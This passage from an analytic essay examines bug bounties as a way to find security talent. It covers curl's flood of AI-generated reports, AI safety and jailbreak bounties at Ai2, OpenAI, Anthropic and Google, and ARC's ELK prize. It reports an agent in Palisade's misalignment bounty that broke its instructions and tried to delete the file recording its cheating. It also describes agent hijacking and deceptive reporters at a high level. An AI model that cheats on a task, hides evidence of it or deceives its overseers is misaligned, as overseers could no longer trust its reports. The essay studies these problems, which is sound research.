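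Most participants earn little or nothing, which is the main criticism of bounties as a way to make a living. Hack the Pentagon had 1,410 participants but only 138 qualifying reports, so at least 1,272 participants, or 90%, must have gone unpaid. Claims Journal (2016) reported that one hacker received $15,000, about a fifth of all the money paid to hunters. curl paid a little over $100,000 in almost seven years, or about $15,000 a year shared among everyone who found something.

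The Pentagon also paid only for unique flaws. A hunter who independently found a flaw a day after someone else earned nothing despite showing the same skill, so earnings understate a hunter's ability. People who can't afford weeks of unpaid searching may drop out before they build a record.

Many hunters put up with this because they are learning. Akgul and colleagues (2023) surveyed and interviewed hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* and found that they valued money and learning most. Reputation was among the least important motives. Ramos and Prins report similar motives, but both studies rely on self-reports, and neither measures how much hunters learned.

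Some hunters did find jobs through bounties. David Dworken was 18 and in his last year of high school when he reported several flaws to the Pentagon. He had heard about the program on the radio, according to Northeastern, the university he later attended. He was offered an internship, according to the headline of WTVR's *Teen who hacked Pentagon websites offered internship* (2016). *The DOD's SWAT Team of Nerds* (Mattingly, 2021) reports that Jack Cable, one of HackerOne's top 100 hackers of all time, joined the Defense Digital Service straight from high school and helped run the Pentagon's later bounties.

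These cases show that a teenager could use a bounty record to get a government's attention, but not how often that happens. Dworken was one of two participants Carter singled out from more than 1,400, and he had already taken part in other bounties. No study seems to have followed a whole group of new bounty hunters to see how many ended up in security jobs, or compared them with similar people who never took part.

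### curl's bounty, from 2019 to 2026

curl began paying for flaws in April 2019. By the time the program closed in January 2026, hunters had reported 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and received over $100,000, most of it from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays for flaws in widely used free software. That is around $1,150 per flaw, close to what the Pentagon spent.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reports per confirmed vulnerability |
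|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 to spring 2022 | 129 | 13% | 7.6 |
| April 2019 to about the end of 2023 | 415 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week by September | Below 5% | More than 20 |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | 6–7 |

curl had always received bad reports from people Stenberg calls "luck seekers", who ran a simple scanner over the code and sent in the results hoping for a reward. Maintainers could dismiss these almost at a glance, but AI made bad reports harder to dismiss. In December 2023 a user reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was neat and detailed, and it included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the relevant code three times without finding the overflow and asked where it was. He got several rounds of invented answers and closed the report that afternoon.

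By 2025, maintainers were doing this constantly. Fewer than one report in twenty was real, compared with about one in seven before. At three or four reports a week, the team could go well over a month without receiving a real one. Stenberg blamed AI, but he also thought that hunters had already found many of the easy flaws and that more of them were exaggerating what they found. HackerOne's data showed no such surge in comparable programs for Ruby, Node and Rails, three other free software projects, so curl was an extreme case.

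Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to make things up. Some people had suggested charging a small fee for each report instead, but he rejected that because a fee would be awkward to collect internationally and would deter some people with real findings. A fee would have excluded the unknown outsiders whom bounties are good at finding.

curl stopped paying at the end of January and moved its reports to GitHub. GitHub's reporting system turned out to lack features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. The flood then resumed, but the reports were good. In daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published in April, Stenberg wrote that the confirmed share was back to 15 or 16%, at about twice the volume of 2025. Nearly every report showed signs of AI. The payments have not come back, and curl's disclosure policy stated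 in late October that the project never offers rewards.

Stenberg doesn't credit the improvement in report quality to the end of the rewards. When someone asked what curl had done differently, he answered, under his username bagder, that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The evidence mostly supports him. Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, and those projects had not all changed their rules at the same time. That was an informal poll on social media, though, and ending the rewards may still have driven away some of the worst reporters. Stronger evidence is that the number of reports doubled after curl stopped paying, so most of these people must have had some other reason to send them, or found that with AI it took almost no effort.

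### Good reports and too few people to check them

Better reports made the maintainers' work harder, because a true report needs a severity rating, a fix and a public advisory, while a false one could be closed once they recognized it as false. In May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

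The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, a break that Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In October, new reports reached about ten a day for a time, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24. Some of the reports were clearly worth having, since that month's release fixed more than twenty vulnerabilities, a record for the project. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one of them as high severity, the first since 2023.

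Much of the rest concerns bugs that may never hurt anyone. curl has many options, and AI models try combinations of them that no real application is likely to use. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl a single automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs. The last report got the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

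Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to something real, but only 11% were what they were reported to be. The maintainers had recently raised their bar for a low-severity vulnerability, which explains some of the difference. An earlier scan by Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team agreed with one (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026, daniel.haxx.se).

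Finding flaws has become far cheaper than checking them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a talk in October, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and Contrast has security software to sell, but Stenberg's own estimate is hours to days per report.

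### Bounty programs in late 2026

Larger organizations have run into the same problem. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Apple limited open reports in August because unchecked AI findings had filled its review queue. On October 1 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027. The program had paid $100 to $31,337 per flaw. Google said in a statement that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports about attacks on its software supply chain, and its other bounties remain open.

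Google's complaint is hard to reconcile with Stenberg's statement in *ignore the slop* (2026) that false reports have practically disappeared since spring. Perhaps Google's rewards still attract people who will send anything, while curl offers no reward. Google may also count reports of real bugs with no security impact as invalid, while curl, which receives a great many of them, may not count them as false. Neither has published enough detail to explain the difference.

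GitHub has kept its public program open but made it harder to flood with reports. In May it urged newcomers to include a working demonstration of the flaw. Since July, hunters without a good enough record on HackerOne have been allowed up to four initial reports to establish one. That is a tight limit. If each report had a 15% chance of being valid, roughly curl's average, a newcomer would have a 48% chance of getting at least one right in four. A careful beginner should do better, but one or two honest misjudgments now matter much more than they used to.

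CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) says HackerOne reported a record third quarter, and that HackenProof, a smaller platform, now handles 70% of submissions without human involvement. Automation may keep programs open, but a beginner who gets an automatic rejection loses the explanation from an engineer that made bounties useful for learning.

### What a confirmed flaw now shows about its finder

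Until recently, a hunter usually had to understand a flaw to get it confirmed. Building a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw on demand, was among the hardest parts. Stenberg says building one now takes "a prompt or two". He also says curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all of which involved AI to some extent. An employer who sees a confirmed flaw on a résumé can still be sure that the flaw was real, but can no longer infer that the applicant could explain it or could have found it without help.

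The open hacking contests lost their value as a test of skill in the same way. Unlike a contest solution, a bounty report is useful to the software's owner whoever or whatever found the flaw. Companies can keep improving their products through bounties that no longer identify talented people, and they may not notice or mind. The same could happen with bounties for the behavior of AI models.

Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) that hunters who all use the same models share the same blind spots, which leaves room for human expertise. Her company depends on those hunters, but curl's experience supports the first part of her argument. Its maintainers now receive detailed duplicate reports from people who seem to have run the same tools. If they did, a flaw that only one person reported is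 better evidence of skill than one that five people reported in the same week.

The share of a hunter's reports that are confirmed also shows how well the hunter judges findings. Suppose two hunters each have five confirmed vulnerabilities, but one sent six reports and the other sent 45. The first must have thrown out most of the weak findings before reporting, which takes judgment that AI models still lack. GitHub counts only confirmed reports when it invites hunters, although its limit on newcomers does penalize careless reporting. A company could learn more by asking the hunter a few questions about the flaw, as Stenberg did in 2023, but overwhelmed maintainers have little time for interviews.

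curl has meanwhile opened up a different kind of practice. Since October 26 it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, a change that Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* as a way to share the load. Over 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026), he invites anyone to comment on whether a new report describes a vulnerability, a mere bug or neither. The main cost is that attackers can read the reports too, and get a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the repair.

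A beginner could practice triage on these reports by writing down a verdict on each one before the maintainers give theirs, then comparing the two. The scoring would need care, because someone who answered "just a bug" to all 45 of Anthropic's findings would have missed every vulnerability and still agreed with the maintainers 80% of the time.

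## Bounties for unsafe model behavior at Ai2 and OpenAI

curl's maintainers often disagree with hunters about whether a bug is a vulnerability, but both sides know roughly what the program should do. Language models have no such specification. A chatbot that invents a court case may be making an error that its developer expected at about that rate, or it may have a deeper problem. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, it left out model safety issues because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It has since begun paying for some kinds of unsafe behavior, and other organizations have tried their own ways of defining a flaw.

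### Levermore's proposal

Patrick Levermore made a detailed case for "AI safety bounties" in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a think tank. These bounties would reward people for getting a model to behave harmfully, rather than for finding flaws in ordinary software.

Levermore did not expect developers to learn much from individual reports. The closest precedent was OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, which drew 1,500 entries and gave 20 winners $500 each in credits. One researcher felt that OpenAI's staff had learned nothing valuable from the entries. Levermore thought bounties were more promising as a source of talent. They would help people learn to stress-test models and attract some who already had relevant skills, and the best participants could go on to work for auditors or red teams.

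Finding a capable hunter through bounties costs far more than the $50 or so that Levermore calculated to show that bounties find people cheaply. Levermore divided HackerOne's annual payouts by its number of registered hackers, but anyone can register, and according to the same report, fewer than 1% of accounts had ever earned a cash prize. HackerOne had about a million accounts and had paid out some $230 million in total, or at least $23,000 for each account that had earned anything. That may still be a fair price, since companies also learned about their flaws.

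In Levermore's preferred design, an independent evaluator such as ARC Evals (now METR) would publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and pay anyone who showed that a public model crossed one. Prizes would run from $1,000 to $1 million, with an expected total of $500,000. Smaller awards would go to people who met easier criteria, because their results would suggest talent for the work. Levermore wanted precise thresholds because organizers of other AI prizes had found that vague criteria put off strong researchers. ARC had learned something similar from its ELK prize, a contest for alignment ideas.

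Levermore's main worry was that bounties might spread harmful knowledge. A company can often patch a software flaw before the hunter publishes it, but a method for getting a model to explain how to make a pathogen may be much harder to block, and other people can copy it. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, argued that well-funded criminals would find such methods anyway, so it was better for well-meaning people to find them first. This argument is weaker when applied to amateurs, who might never find a method themselves but could easily follow a published one. Levermore concluded that trials were safe enough in 2023, but recommended reviewing the risk every year as models improved.

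### OLMo and its model card

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, tried a different standard in August 2024. It had its open model, OLMo, tested at DEF CON, where 495 people took part over two days. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the organizers' perspective.

The organizers defined a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope, so they first had to state both. They did this in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that a second model, WildGuard, filtered out harmful requests and answers. They deliberately made these claims too ambitious, which gave the hackers plenty to disprove.

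A single bad answer can't disprove a claim about a system that everyone expects to fail sometimes. Suppose a developer writes in a model card that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. Even if that is true, someone who tries 40 requests has an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure. Ten failures in 40 would be strong evidence against the claim, since a filter that stops 95% of requests would fail that often in only about one in 50,000 such tests. But this calculation assumes a fair sample, and hackers look for requests that will fail. A convincing report therefore has to define a category of requests and show that the model often fails on it.

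Staff from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports. They asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts in which OLMo had behaved well. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports to a small peer review. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they gave one example of a known weakness.

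Many participants found this frustrating, so the panel added $50 awards for interesting single prompts to the $500 awards for systematic flaws. It received so many one-off jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) that it stopped paying for them after the first day. In total, it paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

One participant, a security engineer, earned $2,350 of that. The engineer began by submitting one-off jailbreaks and was annoyed when the panel rejected them. After several conversations with the panel, the engineer produced systematic evidence and won two $500 awards, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 awards. The other 494 participants shared $5,050, enough for at most ten $500 awards.

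This is only one case, but the engineer learned to measure how often a safeguard fails, a basic skill in AI evaluation. The panel could also question people in person about their reports.

The model card had limits as a standard. Its broad wording implied that OLMo could be used for legal advice, but a participant with a background in policy research showed that the model readily gave such advice and invented some of it. The organizers responded by changing the card to rule out legal advice, which warned users who read it but left the model unchanged. A developer could answer every report this way, or write a card so vague that no behavior could contradict it.

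The panel also had to judge questions that the card could not settle: whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and whether a request was harmful when that depended on the user's purpose or local law. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organizers had connected WildGuard more permissively than they intended. Instead of blocking the answer when WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. Many of the reported flaws reflected this setup, which nobody had described to the participants.

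### OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents

OpenAI avoids most of these disputes by paying for a narrower set of outcomes. OpenAI (2026) announced its public Safety Bug Bounty in March. The program focuses mainly on hijacked AI agents, such as one that follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends the user's private data to a stranger. OpenAI will pay for a report of such an attack if the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for reports of some other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around account bans.

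General jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if the hunter identifies a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix. It has addressed its 2023 objection by paying mainly for unsafe behavior that resembles an ordinary bug.

The 50% rule makes reports quick to check. If an attack works half the time, OpenAI has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once in five attempts. If it works 5% of the time, OpenAI would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. The rule also excludes hunters who just got lucky, a problem in Gray Swan's contests.

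But the threshold may also exclude serious attacks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it far too high because a single success can do a lot of damage. This is a good objection where attackers can easily repeat an attack. If 10,000 agents read a hidden instruction that hijacks 5% of them, about 500 would be hijacked. According to the post, the program's detailed rules allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high, but the hunter must prove that the result was not a fluke.

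The rewards are small. *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* (Quinn) gives a maximum of $7,500. OpenAI's security bounty paid up to $100,000 at the time and now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses, as *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November. Quinn counted 417 rewarded reports in the security program and two in the new safety program. The Forum post later counted six in the safety program, with a recent average payment of $250, the minimum.

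The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Hunters may also not know about the program, or OpenAI may be rejecting reports it should pay for. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or why. With curl, by contrast, anyone who suspects unfair treatment can read the report and the maintainers' reply.

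### One prompt for a fixed list of questions

OpenAI runs separate, private bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make the model answer all five of the company's biosafety questions. The prompt had to work from a new chat without triggering moderation.

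Earlier rounds used ten questions. OpenAI (2025) opened applications for the first round, for ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. The next was OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Both also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered using several different prompts. The GPT-5.5 terms list no such prize, although they allow smaller awards for partial success. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the biology bounty an ongoing program and doubled the main reward to $50,000.

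With a fixed list, judges don't have to decide what counts as dangerous for each report. They still need to know enough biology to recognize a full answer, but they can prepare for a handful of questions. The result provides much less evidence about dangerous requests that are not on the list. It also provides little evidence about a patient attacker who uses a different trick for each question, so dropping the $10,000 prize was a loss.

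Anthropic uses a similar design, and in 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In February 2025, the company opened an eight-level demonstration to more people. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another with a borderline universal one, and two with several separate jailbreaks.

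Later that year, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a higher maximum of $25,000 for an unreleased system. The Forum post puts the 2026 maximum at $35,000. It also describes Google's program, which pays up to $20,000 and is closer to OpenAI's public bounty. Google rewards reports of AI products that take harmful actions or leak private data, but not reports of models that only produce forbidden content.

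### Paying for misalignment

Most misalignment falls outside all of these programs. A model that hides a goal or deliberately does badly on a test may cause no immediate harm, and its developer may have no discrete way to fix it. OpenAI's public bounty could cover an agent that does something destructive without an attacker's help, but the hunter would have to show that the harm is plausible and material.

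Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran a bounty specifically for misalignment in August and September 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes how entrants submitted a prompt and a packaged computer environment, in which Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model. An AI judge checked the logs for misaligned behavior, and people chose the winners. Palisade received 295 submissions and gave nine awards, worth $3,750 in total.

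In the winning entry, the agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between stacks. The prompt told it to work out every move itself, without programming, but it wrote a program anyway. When the game detected this and created a file to record the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file.

Anyone can check the log to see what the agent did, but agreeing on what the behavior means is harder because the entrant designed the situation. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could keep refining a submission until the agent misbehaved, which is different from finding misbehavior in ordinary use. They did not test whether small changes to a prompt would make the behavior disappear, which an auditor would want to know before calling the behavior a general tendency.

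The judges' eight criteria included whether a case arose without contrived prompts and whether it was likely to go viral. The second criterion suited Palisade's aim of raising public awareness, but it means a prize is only partly evidence of research skill, since it also reflects a talent for finding good stories. Palisade published the submissions, so an employer can read an entrant's work and judge it.

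| Program | What earns a reward | Top reward | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo at DEF CON, 2024 | Systematic evidence that contradicts the model card | $500 per flaw, plus a $1,000 bonus | Behavior the card makes no claim about |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Mainly hijacked agents and leaked data | $7,500 | General jailbreaks, most unreliable attacks |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | One prompt that clears a fixed biology challenge | $50,000 | Other dangers and questions |
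| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty | A jailbreak that works across set biology questions | $35,000 | Other dangers and questions |
| Google, AI bounty | Harmful actions, leaked data and similar security failures | $20,000 | Forbidden content, false statements |
| Palisade, 2025 | A reproducible case that judges find convincing | $1,000 | Behavior that is hard to stage or explain |

### Legal protection for outside testers

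People who test a model outside a bounty program may be breaking the company's terms of service, and the company can close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed safe harbors for research on AI safety as well as security. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that they examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that most existing promises covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also kept sole discretion over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to "academic model safety research" after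 seeing an early draft of the proposal.

Testers fear lawsuits, and in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said they also worry about losing their accounts and their chances of a job at the companies they test. The worry about jobs is especially bad for a training pipeline, because newcomers who want those jobs have the most reason to keep quiet about what they find.

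In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor was meant to extend earlier protections, including the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research, to AI. HackerOne defines a safe harbor as an organization's promise about its own legal action, so it can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose service an agent uses during a test. In its safety bounty, OpenAI tells hunters who test connections to outside services to follow those services' terms.

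Many companies offer testers much less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, which would help testers who fear for their job prospects. Many of the researchers the team spoke to did not know about existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

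Longpre and colleagues also built a shared form that can send one report to several organizations. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but the person who finds it currently has to notify each company separately.

### Hiring and secret track records

Levermore hoped that the best hunters would move into full-time jobs, but there is little public evidence that safety bounties have led to any. McGregor and colleagues report awards but no hires, and OpenAI's announcements do not mention recruitment. Gray Swan does say it has hired people from its contests. Companies rarely announce individual hires, so some bounty hunters may well have found jobs this way. Employers would presumably be interested in the security engineer who won almost a third of the money at DEF CON.

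Winners of the biology bounties have a harder time showing what they did because they must sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. This is reasonable, since a published universal jailbreak would spread the kind of knowledge that worried Levermore. But as in the open contests, an award alone doesn't show how much of the work was the winner's own, and the published terms for GPT-5.5 don't forbid automated searches. Other employers can't study a winner's method as OpenAI can, so most of the information about talent stays with OpenAI.

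Secrecy can also hide useful evidence about the models. Levermore pointed out that people were already posting examples of bad behavior online, where policymakers could see them, and that a private bounty might pay those people to stop posting publicly. The report recommends publishing submissions by default and removing dangerous details, as OpenAI did with some examples in its GPT-4 technical report.

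The biology bounties are also hard for newcomers to enter. OpenAI invites red-teamers it already trusts and asks other applicants for their affiliation and experience. Some screening is sensible when the task is to extract information about biological weapons, but it favors people already established in the field. The Forum post suggests letting newcomers prove themselves first in a test environment with no sensitive information. OpenAI could also invite people with enough confirmed findings in its public safety bounty, much as GitHub does for its private program.

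With a winner's consent, a company could confirm the person's name, the model and the result without revealing the prompts. This would give winners a record to show employers, with about as much detail as HackerOne gave for the four teams that beat Anthropic's challenge. An employer who wanted to know more could train a model to refuse questions about a harmless topic, such as cheese, and watch the applicant try to get it to answer.

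## The ELK prize: a contest for ideas judged by experts

Security's methods are probably hardest to copy in conceptual alignment research, because many of the ideas in that field concern models that don't exist yet. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried in early 2022. It offered prizes of up to $50,000 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report honestly what it knows.

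### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that holds a diamond to explain the problem. An AI system runs the vault's defenses. Its predictor forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any given sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. People judge by the forecast video because many of the action sequences are too complicated for them to follow.

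Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but people can't see the tampering in the video. They want to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get a true answer.

The obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's calculations. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones. But two different kinds of reporter would get a perfect score on the simple cases. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video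 fools people, and in those cases nobody can supply reliable answers to train on.

### Builder and breaker

ARC works on this problem by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible case in which it would produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the case is inconsistent or that training would still produce the honest reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

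In one round, the builder suggests having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool human observers. The operator, who knows what really happened, then labels the training data. If the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer would then get the answer wrong in training, but an honest one would get it right.

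The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an observer thorough enough to check all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well in training as the honest one. Later the AI finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The thorough observer would miss it, so the reporter reports that the diamond is safe. The breaker has shown that the strategy fails without building a vault or training a model.

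A counterexample serves part of the purpose of a flag in a capture-the-flag contest. The breaker has to show that the reporter's answer is clearly wrong, and that the model understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly. Other people can check this reasoning, and a newcomer's counterexample counts as much as a famous researcher's. A counterexample can show that a strategy fails, but the lack of one doesn't show that the strategy works, because the breakers may not have been imaginative enough.

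ARC also sets a deliberately severe standard, under which a counterexample counts if it is possible, even if it is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterward, leaving too little time to find another. They also expect to make faster progress on simple imaginary cases than on messy real systems. One reader of ARC's results objected that this standard excludes the most promising solutions, since training data rarely determine what a model learns and any solution may have to assume something about the model's structure. If that is right, the game could reward people for skill at a version of the problem that has no solution. Mark Xu, one of ARC's two researchers, put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

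### The 2022 contest

Entrants could win a prize without solving ELK. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) promised $5,000 for any strategy that handled every counterexample published so far. The $50,000 prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also offered to answer every question, however basic, and to comment on rough outlines by email.

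In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one person asked whether a counterexample would still count if a theorem showed it was exponentially unlikely. Another suggested protecting the diamond with a plexiglass box full of sensors. An open contest attracts both people with technical questions and people with simple physical fixes, and the organizers have to read what all of them write.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The table shows four of the main ideas.

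| Idea | Why it might favor honesty | How it could fail | Award for the best versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary more | Two situations can look identical on camera but need different honest answers | The reporter makes up a different plausible story each time | Honorable mention |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | True answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in answers that people can't check | Prize, if the proposal blocked the simplest codes |
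| Penalize sudden changes in answers | A person's belief can flip when the world has hardly changed | A tiny change inside the predictor may stand for a large change in the world | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for ever stronger predictors | Staying honest may need only small updates | The predictor may start to model the world in a new way that is hard to translate | Prize |

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, suggested the penalty on sudden changes. A thief might raise a fake picture in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the movement falls between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so an honest reporter gives almost the same answers for both. A human simulator's answer changes from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its information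 about the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes what is stored but reverses its meaning, so here the honest reporter is the one whose answers change suddenly.

The quality of the entries surprised ARC, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Most explored approaches ARC had already considered, which made the contest an expensive way to get new ideas. But the overlap reflects mildly well on the entrants, because many outsiders reached the same ideas as full-time researchers within weeks, although the published report had given all of them the same starting point.

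### What judging cost

Two ARC researchers judged 197 proposals. Even at an hour per proposal, the reading would have taken them about two and a half weeks if they split it, not counting time spent answering questions. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It said it had no doubt made mistakes and did not have time to correct them. The contest also got harder as it went on, because ARC applied each counterexample it posted to later entries.

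One dispute in the comments on the results shows why an hour may not be enough. An entrant argued that no known counterexample defeated one of their proposals. Christiano offered one, and the entrant replied that it applied to a different idea. After several long exchanges about how to write the proposal down precisely, Christiano realized that he had been reading the entrant's second submission instead of the fifth. He then agreed that the approach seemed more promising than similar ones, and sketched a new objection that he said was not yet formal. Two capable people had spent most of the argument establishing what the proposal was, whereas curl's maintainers and a bug hunter can at least run the same code when they disagree.

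People who agree on a verdict may still disagree about how much it matters. ARC rejected one group of proposals because a dishonest reporter could scramble its own workings beyond recognition. A commenter pointed to estimates that the strongest known scrambling methods would need astronomical amounts of computation even for tiny programs. Christiano replied that scrambling increases the computation only by a constant factor, which a large enough gap between the two reporters would outweigh. The commenter accepted that the counterexample was good enough under the contest's rules but still thought it would not hold in practice.

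An earlier contest had also run short of judges' time. In late 2017, Christiano helped run the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, which paid $15,000 to six winners from more than 40 entries, according to *AI alignment prize winners and next round*. LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, records that the four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The organizers said that the demands on their time and the prize's lack of prestige were bottlenecks.

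### Entries that a computer can test

Entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie, Perez and colleagues ran later in 2022, were easier to check. Larger language models usually do better at a task than smaller ones, and entrants had to find tasks at which they do worse. Each entry was a dataset of questions with answers, which the organizers ran on models of different sizes to see whether scores fell as the models got larger.

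One winning task asked a model to finish a famous saying with a different last word. Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and write the familiar ending. A computer could test this without anyone judging the entrant's reasoning, but reviewers still had to decide whether a task was new and whether the failure mattered. They were strict, awarding eleven third prizes but no second prizes and no $100,000 grand prize.

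Other people could also retest the findings as models improved. Google researchers tried the eleven winning tasks on a larger model and found that scores still worsened steadily on only four. On six, they fell and then rose again. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on a task about judging past bets by the odds instead of the outcome. These results make the original findings less worrying, but they also show a strength of the format. Anyone with a new model could test whether a winning entry still held, which isn't possible with an ELK proposal.

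Researchers have since made part of ELK testable by planting the flaw in a model, as in AuditBench. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. A method succeeds if it recovers the right answer from the model's internal activity even when the model's output is wrong, and the best one closed 89% of the gap. A contest built on such models could rank entrants automatically. However, it would reward methods that work on today's models, while ARC wanted ideas that would survive the worst case, so making entries easier to check may mean testing a different skill.

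### Whether the contest found people

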